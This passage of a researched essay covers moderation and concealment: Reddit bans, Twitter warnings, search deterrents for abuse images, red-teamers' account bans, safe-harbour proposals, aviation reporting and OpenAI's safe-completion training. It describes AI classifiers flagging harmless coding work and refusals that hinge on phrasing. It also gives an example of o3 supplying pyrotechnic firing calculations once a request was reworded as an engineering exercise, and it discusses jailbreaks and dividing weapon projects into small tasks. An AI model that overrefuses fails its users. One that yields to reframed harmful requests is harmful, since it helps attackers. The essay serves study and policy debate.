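| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 19.3% |
| Stopped posting, matched users | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Deleted their account, matched users | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| Fall in use of hate words, relative to matched users | 91% | 81% |

If nobody appears in both categories, the bans led about 11.5 per cent of each forum's contributors to abandon accounts they would otherwise have kept.

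To measure hate speech among the users who stayed, the researchers listed words that were far more common in the two forums than elsewhere on Reddit. They then kept the words that people used mainly to express hate, 18 for one forum and 23 for the other. Use of the words on the longer, unfiltered lists fell by 82 and 59 per cent.

Some of this fall was inevitable, because the earlier counts included posts in the forums that Reddit then closed. People's behavior in other forums is better evidence. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 other forums where former r/fatpeoplehate contributors at least doubled their posting, and 275 where contributors to the racist forum did. They found no significant rise in hate words in these forums, either among the arrivals or among everyone else. Members of the banned forums who returned under new names would have counted as "everyone else", so if many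 had come to these forums and used the same hate words, the study should have detected a rise.

The word lists came from posts written before the first closure, so they would miss any code word invented afterwards. On Instagram, the same method would have recorded a fall in "thighgap" but missed the altered spelling "thyghgapp".

Even so, the bans appear to have worked on Reddit. Members created replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also heard that other forums tried not to attract the administrators' attention, and suggested that those forums' rules may have restrained the newcomers.

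The researchers concluded that Reddit had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful. They found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a rival site where similar forums continued. That is equivalent to about 7 per cent of the contributors they tracked, and others may have moved there under different names.

### Communities that moved to their own sites

Two later cases let researchers compare activity before and after a community moved off Reddit. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks, and often women, for their lack of a partner. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Both communities set up public websites and urged members to move there.

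Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted this model to the daily figures:

y = α0 + β0t + αi + βit

Here y is a measure such as the number of posts on day t, and i is 0 before the move and 1 after it. α is the sudden change at the move, and β is the change in the trend. The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when people were rushing to register.

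Daily posts fell from their earlier averages by about 14,400 (55 per cent) in the Trump community and 2,650 (73 per cent) in the incel community. Both communities also gained fewer new members. The remaining members posted more per head, but the people who moved had already been unusually active, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the bans motivated them to post more. Among users with the same name on both sites, typical activity fell by about 43 per cent in the Trump community and 31 per cent in the incel community.

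The most active quarter of these users cut back the most, to about a quarter of their earlier posting, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. This is less reassuring than it seems, because people selected for an exceptionally busy period are usually less busy in the next one. Consistent with this, the least active quarter roughly doubled their posting.

The researchers also used automated toxicity scores to compare posts from before and after the move, looking only at users who had written at least one toxic post in each period. In the Trump community, the share of these users' posts that were toxic rose by about 32 per cent. In the incel community it rose by 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Hostile language increased in both groups.

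A smaller but angrier community can still produce less abuse. When members of the Trump community wrote about their favourite targets, such as Democrats, the toxic share of posts initially rose by 42 per cent. If the toxic share rose that much across all their posts, a 55 per cent drop in posting would still cut the number of toxic posts by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64). But this calculation is a poor guide to the risk of violence, because a single person whom the new site has made more extreme is enough for an attack.

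The study supports banning a community early if the platform intends to ban it eventually, because a ban slows recruitment and so leaves fewer members to move elsewhere. A slower approach can go wrong, as it did with r/The_Donald. In June 2019, Reddit quarantined the forum, which hid it from search results and put a warning page in front of it. The moderators then built a backup site and advertised it to members, so it was ready when Reddit stopped most of them from posting eight months after the quarantine. A graduated response, which starts mild and becomes severe only with repetition or evidence of danger, gives people time to change their behaviour, but an organised group can use that time to prepare to leave.

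The moves displaced users more than they hid them. Thousands of people kept their old usernames, and anyone could read the new sites, so researchers and the police could still follow these users after Reddit lost sight of them. A community that scatters into private channels is much harder to follow, as with the jailbreakers who reportedly left Reddit for Discord.

### A warning from a stranger on Twitter

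A platform can also warn people before it bans them. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tested such warnings on Twitter in the summer of 2020. They saved the follower lists of accounts that Twitter seemed likely to suspend. When Twitter suspended some of those accounts, the researchers selected 4,327 followers who had used a hateful word in at least 3 per cent of their recent tweets.

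They randomly assigned these followers to receive one of six public warnings or none. The warnings named the suspended account, suggested that hateful language was the reason, and pointed out that the recipient could be suspended next. The researchers, not Twitter, sent the warnings, using accounts they had created with about 100 followers each.

Over the next week, the warnings reduced the share of tweets with hateful words by 0.7 percentage points, from a starting average of about 7 per cent. For somebody who sent eight tweets a day, that is a drop from roughly four such tweets a week to three and a half. The researchers found no lasting effect over a month. In NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), Yildirim, the lead author, calls the impact temporary.

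The most polite version of the warning acknowledged the recipient's right to speak freely before mentioning the risk. It may have cut hateful language by 15 to 20 per cent, while warnings that stressed what the user would lose had the smallest effects. But the differences between the six versions were too small to show that politeness made a warning work better. Yildirim and colleagues also considered that the warnings might have made people think about their language without frightening them.

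None of the warnings seemed to make people more hateful, which is evidence against the idea that any threat provokes defiance. An official message from Twitter might provoke a different reaction, though. The experiment also can't rule out concealment, because it counted words from a fixed list, so a user who replaced a slur with a coded insult would have been counted as less hateful.

Twitter intervened even earlier, by asking people to reconsider an offensive reply before they sent it. According to Yildirim and colleagues, 34 per cent of those who saw the prompt reviewed the reply or did not send it. A user who has not yet posted has less to defend and loses nothing by taking the advice.

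### Explaining why a post disappeared

Many people who break a rule don't know what they did wrong. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a moderator or automated tool had removed one of their posts. Thirty-seven per cent did not understand why, and only 18 per cent agreed that the removal was appropriate.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), a companion study of 32 million posts, found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of another removal, and that explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. UF Warrington College of Business describes research on about 10,000 Reddit users who committed fewer violations and wrote better-liked posts after a removal, especially when they got an explanation.

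Moderators did not give these explanations at random. They may have made more effort with users who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and those users would probably have improved anyway. A fall in removals could also mean that users had learned what moderators notice. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who, Why, and How* that earlier research did not establish whether users were following the rules or evading them.

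Their own study of 11.8 million Reddit removals from 2021 to 2025 doesn't settle this. It counts users as compliant to the extent that they neither cut back sharply on posting nor keep having posts removed. A user who slipped forbidden posts past the moderators would therefore score high on compliance.

The study is more informative about people who withdraw. Users reduced their posting most after a removal by an anonymous "modteam" account, less after one by a named moderator, and least after one by a bot. The result for bots may be partly due to the kind of violations they handle. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an impersonal group account discourages people, so a platform that hides its moderators' names to protect them may lose participation.

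The effects of wording depended on the offence. Longer explanations and direct address were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones, where appeals to emotion or to concern for others did better. The researchers tested 480 such combinations, and 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so the general pattern deserves more confidence than any single result.

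A randomised trial on Reddit shows more clearly what people do when a system tells them which rule they are about to break. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which covered 33 forums whose moderators wrote automatic checks for draft posts. One forum for questions, for example, blocked any title that did not end in a question mark and told the user how to fix it. Over 63 days, the trial randomly assigned 97,616 people who started a draft to see such guidance or not.

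With guidance, people submitted 13 per cent fewer posts, but the number still up after three days rose by 5.8 per cent. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35 per cent fewer posts. Removals by human moderators did not change significantly.

More posts survived because many users corrected a real mistake. Others may have changed just enough to pass the automatic check, so a human had to remove posts the filter would once have caught. Precise instructions help most when the rule is about the text itself, as when a user only has to add a question mark. They help much less when the text is only a clue to a harmful purpose, because a user who swaps a forbidden word for a synonym may still be committing the same offence.

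### Warnings to people searching for abuse images

Search companies face a more serious version of this problem when people look for child sexual abuse material. In 2013 Google and Microsoft began removing such material more aggressively from their results and showing warnings for certain searches. In a 2015 study using data from Google, Bing and the Russian search engine Yandex, Chad Steel, a researcher on digital crime, reported a 67 per cent fall in web searches for this material over the year.

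The fall is far larger than any effect in the Twitter experiment, but it was caused by blocked results as well as warnings. People soon stop searching where they find nothing, even if no warning has frightened them. The figures also cover only known search terms. Some users may have switched to unfamiliar code words, and others may have moved to file-sharing networks or the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location.

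A randomised trial can at least isolate the effect of a warning. Researchers can't lead people to illegal images, so Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and colleagues built a fake website that advertised legal pornography with performers who looked barely 18. Visitors who tried to enter saw either no message or one of four warnings. Two described harm to the viewer or to the people in the pictures, and two mentioned that the police could trace visitors or that the material might be illegal.

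Visitors who saw a warning were less likely to enter the site, and the messages about police and the law had the clearest effects. This is good evidence that a short message can deter some people. However, the trial recorded only whether visitors entered one site, not what they did afterwards. People curious about legal material may also give up more easily than those who have collected illegal images for years.

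A British project combined a warning with an offer of help. From March 2022, people in the UK who searched for certain terms on Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, saw a warning and a chatbot. The chatbot told them about Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, developed the project with the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images from the web.

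The University of Tasmania evaluated the first 18 months. Searches for abuse material on Pornhub in the UK fell over the period, and most people who triggered the warning did not search for such material again in the same session. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 clicks to the helpline's website and roughly 68 calls or online chats.

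That is about one click for every 5,700 times the chatbot appeared. The true share of people who sought help must be higher, because one person could trigger the chatbot many times and others may have searched an ambiguous term innocently. Some may have remembered the helpline's name and called later. Even if only a few dozen people got in touch, a conversation that stops one of them from abusing a child would be worth a great deal.

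The evaluation had no comparable group of UK users who saw no warning, so other changes could explain some of the decline. Pornhub's records also could not show whether people who stopped searching there had lost interest or gone to another site. No one has tracked the same people across services after a warning. The trials therefore suggest that warnings reduce searches on the site that shows them, but their effect on total demand remains uncertain.

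People who did call the helpline could stay anonymous while admitting to thoughts they would hide from almost anyone else, which a ban can't offer. In the earlier model's terms, the service lowered the penalty for candour without lowering the penalty for the crime. A person who wants help can use it without having to trust the police or the website.

### Why some people hid and others stopped

Instagram users could carry on by changing one letter. A Reddit group that lost its forum had to agree on a new one, persuade others to join and keep it open while administrators closed the replacements. For a community, the effort of concealment (c in the earlier model) depends on what other members do, because an empty forum is useless. Someone asking a chatbot for instructions can act alone, so their position is closer to the Instagram user's than to the Reddit contributor's.

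The effect of a rule or warning also depends on what people wanted. A Reddit user who forgot a question mark wanted to publish a post, and could do so by following the rule. Instagram users looking for encouragement to starve wanted what the limit withheld, and some were so ill that an empty results page was unlikely to change their minds. Similarly, a warning to people who search for abuse images may deter mainly the curious, and may leave the most dangerous undeterred or push them somewhere less visible.

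The penalties also differed greatly in size. Twitter users risked losing their accounts, and the messages that stressed this loss had the weakest effects. In Prichard's trial, the threat was a police investigation, and the legal messages worked best. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the size of the penalty explains the results, but a threat can only deter people who believe it. OpenAI's warnings for dangerous requests mostly threaten the loss of an account, which is closer to Twitter's penalty than to a police investigation.

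The studies may disagree partly because they measured success differently. Chancellor and colleagues found evasion partly because they looked for misspelled tags, while the Reddit and Twitter studies counted only words that their researchers already knew to be hateful. Researchers could test this by searching the Reddit posts from 2015 for unfamiliar words that former members of the closed forums began using after the ban, in the kinds of sentence where the old slurs had appeared. If few such words turned up, the case for bans would be considerably stronger.

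## Red-teamers who risk their accounts, and protected reporting in aviation

Red-teamers get round a chatbot's safeguards so that somebody can repair them, whereas most people who get round a social media ban want to carry on doing what the site forbids. But until red-teamers send a report, their prompts look just like an attacker's. To find out whether a model will help make a nerve agent, a tester has to ask it to, then disguise the request as an attacker would, so a detector that works well will flag the tester's account.

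A banned user can lose more than a subscription. A post on OpenAI's forum, *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, lists the conversations, project histories, notes and research threads that a legitimate user may have built up. A banned red-teamer can still email the company about a flaw, but can't easily reproduce it or check whether a fix has worked.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

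Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of the problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Many of the 23 authors test AI systems themselves. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks. To their knowledge, researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection while doing research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how many cases there were or whether the companies were justified.

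The case they did describe was that of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account, though they also stop ordinary abusers from returning. A researcher who pays with a different card after a suspension is evading a ban, even if the purpose is research.

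Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not sue researchers who followed agreed rules, such as respecting other people's privacy, reporting flaws promptly and keeping them confidential for a set time, usually 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts, but it is harder to provide because the company has to tell researchers from attackers. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could hear appeals after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of people who had acted in good faith.

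In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### Warnings in 2024 and flagged developers in 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. Landymore reported for Futurism that some people who tried to make the model reveal it received emails threatening them with loss of access. One was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who said he was jailbreaking the model for research and complained on Twitter that he was now "on the get banned list", according to 80 Level. He protested publicly under his own name, so the threat did not immediately silence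 him.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, including cases in which a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. A tester could now earn money for the sort of result that users received warnings for pursuing in 2024.

Developers who aren't testing AI can also set off the detectors. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a user reports that OpenAI deactivated a paid account on 21 June 2026 and rejected the appeal. The user's team had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to scan its own app for weaknesses. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer reports getting an automated warning about a day after building a tool to export account records from the developer's own system. The warning gave too little information to act on.

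Both posts give only one side, and people who know they broke the rules are less likely to complain in public. We therefore can't tell from them how common such mistakes are. The mistakes are plausible, though, because a scan for weaknesses looks much the same whoever owns the server. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

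A developer who can't tell what caused a warning may avoid the whole subject, like the pupils whose schools monitor them. If the developer stops using AI for security work, their product could be easier to attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company plans to move in most cases from restricting whole accounts to checking individual requests. A wrongly flagged developer would then lose one answer instead of an account, but an attacker would get the same quick feedback that a refusal gives.

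### How much research goes missing

Longpre and colleagues describe how researchers respond to the risk. Some delay their work or narrow it, which may mean testing milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images. Others tell only a few close contacts what they have found, so the public learns of a flaw late or not at all. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may fear losing the chance of a job at the company they criticise.

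This evidence is weak because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, with no count of how many people had done any of these things. The authors point out that their sample excludes researchers who were too worried to start, so it could understate the problem. But they were arguing for a safe harbour, which gave them a reason to emphasise the fears. They do not report that researchers disguised their identity or purpose.

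They have somewhat better evidence of displacement. Red-teamers often chose Meta's Llama models because they could download them and test them on their own computers, where nobody could close their account. A flaw in Llama is worth finding, but it may not exist in the chatbot that millions of people use. But researchers also chose downloadable models so they could examine the models' internal workings, and many kept testing OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

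In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social media platform X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them, according to a headline that Longpre and colleagues cite. A similar survey of AI researchers would need to include people who had dropped a project or never started one.

Testers who use AI to find ordinary security flaws may also have a reason to hide that they use it. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) examined 590 programmes on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws. By its automated count, 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or restricted them, 259 did not mention them and only two explicitly allowed them. pwnkit, which makes an AI testing tool, wrote that the risk in programmes that do not mention automated tools depends on whether reports "look hand-crafted enough to pass triage". This describes an incentive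 to hide the use of AI but does not show that anyone has done so.

HackerOne has good reason to be strict, because unpunished misuse can make a reporting channel useless to honest people as well. According to pwnkit, under its 2026 rules HackerOne punishes invented flaws and floods of poor reports with a final warning, then a year's suspension, then a permanent ban. The software project curl decided to close its bounty programme after receiving too many worthless AI-generated reports, some describing functions that did not exist.

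### Why companies don't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher

Attackers can call themselves researchers, as APT31 did with Gemini. If that claim exempted users from enforcement, attackers would make it to avoid being punished. They can also divide a dangerous project, such as developing a biological weapon, into dozens of harmless-looking tasks, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out.

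Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbour would not protect attackers, because researchers would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This answer works well for lawsuits, since a court can examine what someone did months earlier. It works less well for dangerous information, because if a company later decides that a user was acting in bad faith, it can't take back information the user already has from its model.

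A company could reduce this risk by protecting testers' accounts without relaxing its safeguards. The model would still refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers would still block dangerous answers, but testers would not lose access for trying. But bans are useful partly because they limit how often a person can try, and attackers with the same protection would get unlimited attempts.

### What the companies allow

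OpenAI's general rules forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so its bounty programmes matter a great deal to outsiders. The Safety Bug Bounty, which researchers apply to join, covers attacks that take control of a user's AI agent, for example through hidden text on a web page. These attacks must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme also pays people to show how users could evade suspensions and bans, which is useful knowledge after OpenAI's system missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

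The public programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it can fix. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a separate network of red-teamers whom OpenAI selects and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

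Anthropic also separates ordinary security flaws from jailbreaks. Under the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty, it pays for flaws in its code and infrastructure but asks people to report jailbreaks by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes adversarial testing of models. In both documents, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. It does not promise in either document to leave the researcher's account open.

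Researchers who want to work on jailbreaks can apply to a separate scheme, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which gives successful applicants free access to a version of the latest model for authorised red-teaming. They can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many different prompts, if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Because Anthropic knows who they are before they begin, they don't need a cover story or a second account. This comes close to the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

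But Anthropic chooses the participants, and they must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even the jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed. Some secrecy makes sense for safety, since anyone could copy a published jailbreak. But the agreement also lets the company decide what the public learns about its failures, so the program can't replace independent research.

Google's terms also prohibited jailbreaks in 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues. The company had already announced a bug bounty for generative AI. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) presented the bounty as part of Google's long history of working with outside security researchers.

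### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise to researchers. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research on their own AI systems, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim against them. HackerOne says the standard is in line with several earlier proposals, including the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

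According to HackerOne's guide, a company should not decide by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice, and the company can't withdraw the protection retroactively. This is a clear improvement on leaving the decision to the company's "sole discretion". But adopting the safe harbour does not change what a bounty programme covers, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still exclude jailbreaks. The guide does not mention suspended accounts. An exemption from the terms of service might protect an account, but an automated system could still ban a researcher before anyone checked whether the exemption applied.

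It is unclear who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne names no adopters in its announcement or guide. New programmes get its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, by default, but have to switch on the AI version themselves. pwnkit found the older version in 171 of the 590 programmes and did not count the AI version. Anthropic uses HackerOne, but on 7 May 2026 the AI safe harbour entry was blank in the platform's record of Anthropic's bug bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions about the framework before publication.

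### Why American pilots report to NASA

Aviation has decades of experience in persuading people to report their own mistakes. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon had NASA receive the reports instead, because people would tell more to an agency that could not punish them.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how protected reporting works in aviation. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic fills out a form describing what happened, with their name on a detachable strip. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes identifying details from the report and looks for hazards that others should know about. The FAA promises not to ask for the reporter's identity or use the report as evidence, and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

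The pilot needs the strip if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The violation must also have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years.

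Suppose a mistake would normally bring a 60-day suspension, and the FAA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering it. A pilot who stays silent would be suspended for six days on average. A pilot who made an unprotected report to the FAA would be suspended for the full 60, while one who made a protected report to NASA would only have to fill in the form. A higher penalty therefore makes reporting more attractive, because the report protects the pilot from it, whereas in the chatbot model near the start a higher penalty made concealment more attractive.

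The protection has limits. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached. A pilot can't claim the waiver for deliberately breaking a rule or for a mistake that reveals a lack of competence. But if the deliberate violation was not a crime, the FAA can't use the report itself against the pilot.

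### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark's aviation regulator lost the power to keep reports confidential and then regained it. According to slides by the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007), freedom of information law forced it to disclose the contents of reports in 1997. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996. The timing strongly suggests that people reported less because others could read what they wrote, though the evidence covers only one country over three years and does not come from a controlled experiment.

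Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that the change made reporting compulsory and barred the authorities from disclosing the reports or prosecuting people based on them. Anyone who reported within 72 hours had immunity, except in cases of accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by substance abuse.

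Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a report by an international aviation safety network. That increase overstates how much more candid controllers became. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports were about kinds of event that controllers had hardly reported before. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent.

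The lack of punishment can't explain the whole increase in reports, because it had become illegal not to report. The controllers' employer also briefed them on the new law, appointed six investigators and recording specialists, and told people what had come of their reports. The drop after 1997 is therefore better evidence about confidentiality alone. More reports do not necessarily mean safer flying, although the Danish reports did reveal many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authorities took action.

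Other countries had similar experiences. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how American controllers made far more voluntary reports under a protected programme than they had before. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers in 2000 over an incident at Schiphol, and FlightGlobal cites the effect on reporting as evidence that harsh punishment teaches people to keep quiet.

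Few people in aviation want a complete amnesty. In the foreword to GAIN's report, the psychologist James Reason argues that organisations would then ignore people who knowingly, and often repeatedly, take dangerous risks. He estimates that organisations judge only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be blameworthy. Most people can therefore report safely if the organisation is clear about what it will still punish.

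### From past mistakes to future tests

Pilots report accidental mistakes, but red-teamers break the rules on purpose and plan to do it again, so almost no red-teamer would meet the FAA's first condition for a waiver. Reason's 10 per cent figure doesn't apply to chatbot users either, because it describes trained people at work, who rarely want a crash.

Pilots also gain nothing from their mistakes. If an AI company forgave every jailbreak that a user reported within ten days, an attacker could collect dangerous instructions for nine days, then report the jailbreak and keep both the instructions and the account. Unlike a pilot's report of missing a runway light, a full report of a jailbreak also tells readers how to repeat it.

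The aviation rules fit people who find a flaw by accident much better than red-teamers who look for one. A student might ask an ordinary chemistry question and get a dangerous answer, or a developer might trigger a detector while fixing an app. A company could promise not to ban them based on their reports. Some attackers would claim they found a flaw by accident, but a limit like the FAA's five-year rule would stop them from using that excuse repeatedly.

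Researchers need permission before planned testing, and they have to believe it will hold. New Zealand's aviation regulator decided to punish only recklessness, but the law still allowed it to punish carelessness. According to GAIN, the regulator thought this made many people hesitate to report. Anthropic's "sole discretion" could likewise make red-teamers doubt that their permission will hold, even if the company has never used that discretion unfairly.

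An independent body, such as a university, could combine advance permission with a receipt like NASA's. A researcher would register a test plan with it and get a dated receipt to show the AI company if their account was suspended. The company would not need to know in advance who was testing its model, so it couldn't choose only friendly researchers. The model would still refuse dangerous requests. But the researcher might lose days of work while the company checked the receipt, and an attacker with a convincing plan and a university address might also get a receipt.

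## Partial answers, warnings and verified access in chatbots

Few people will register a test plan before asking a chatbot something. For everyone else, AI companies have been adding responses milder than a ban, such as partial answers, weaker models and 24-hour suspensions. Some of these give users less reason to hide what they want, but others give them more reason to hide it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

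A chatbot trained to refuse has to guess the user's intent, and small changes in wording can change its guess. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tested this on o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. They asked for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 supplied full calculations when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a second version first asked how to light the charge and then requested the same figures.

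Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, answers that include what is safe and leave out the dangerous detail. When given the engineering version, GPT-5 declined to provide any figures. It pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, it writes many replies, and a scoring system gives each one a reward:

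r = h × s

Here s is safety, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1, and a reply can earn a high h by doing the task or by offering good alternatives. Suppose a full recipe has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to write the overview.

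OpenAI also changed how it decides whether a reply is unsafe. It used to consider whether the prompt sought advice on wrongdoing, but now considers whether the reply would make harm materially easier. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad description of well-known methods.

### Safer replies, according to OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the first, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. In the second, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is more realistic, but the models differ in many other ways, so the effect of safety training is harder to isolate. The researchers used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. Another model graded the replies and labelled each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning it could serve good or bad ends.

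GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, training on safe completions instead of refusals improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones, so much of the 10-point gain probably came from other changes in GPT-5. On malicious prompts about illegal acts, the version trained on safe completions did slightly worse than the one trained to refuse, although Yuan and colleagues thought the additional failures were probably less severe.

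They also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological weapons. Of the GPT-5 Thinking replies graded unsafe, 14.7 per cent were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3.

Replies also became more helpful, by more than one point out of four on malicious prompts in the controlled comparison. Some of this gain comes from the scale, which automatically gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion replies as safe in the same comparison, against 87 per cent of the others. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent.

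The study measured what models write and did not follow users to see whether they became more honest. The closest evidence is that people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment disliked partial answers much less than refusals.

### Why a lie gains less, and so does the truth

Users gain less by lying about their reasons when the answer depends less on the reason they give. Leaving aside the risk of detection, suppose someone wants the firing circuit for an attack. With a model that guesses intent, a suspicious-sounding question gets a refusal worth 0 to them, while one presented as coursework gets a full answer worth 10, so lying gains them 10. With a model that evaluates its own output, the suspicious question might get an overview worth 3 and the coursework version a slightly fuller one worth 4. Lying then gains them only 1, which isn't worthwhile if inventing the lie takes effort equivalent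 to 2.

But a user who openly states a harmful purpose does worse than one who gives no purpose. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, someone who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal, even for general information that the model would give anyone else. In the example, stating the purpose is worth 0 to the user, while leaving it out is worth 3 and takes no effort. This rule is hard to object to, since few people would want a chatbot to help someone who has just announced a bombing. But it means that safe completions still leave users with an incentive to omit a bad purpose.

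Users also gain much less from explaining their purpose honestly. A licensed fireworks technician who describes the job may get the same template answer as everybody else, and so has little reason to describe it next time.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Users can then tell that the model is holding something back, which helps honest users look elsewhere but also lets dishonest ones know to try again.

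OpenAI plans to disregard the user's reason altogether for some subjects. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, but users can still ask about the effects on victims and about warning signs. Users therefore gain nothing by inventing a reason, but the rule also withholds the detail from historians, who can find the same facts in other sources.

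Under a stricter rule for teenagers, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons even when their chats show no violent intent. Teenagers will therefore have no reason to lie about their purpose, though they will have more reason to lie about their age.

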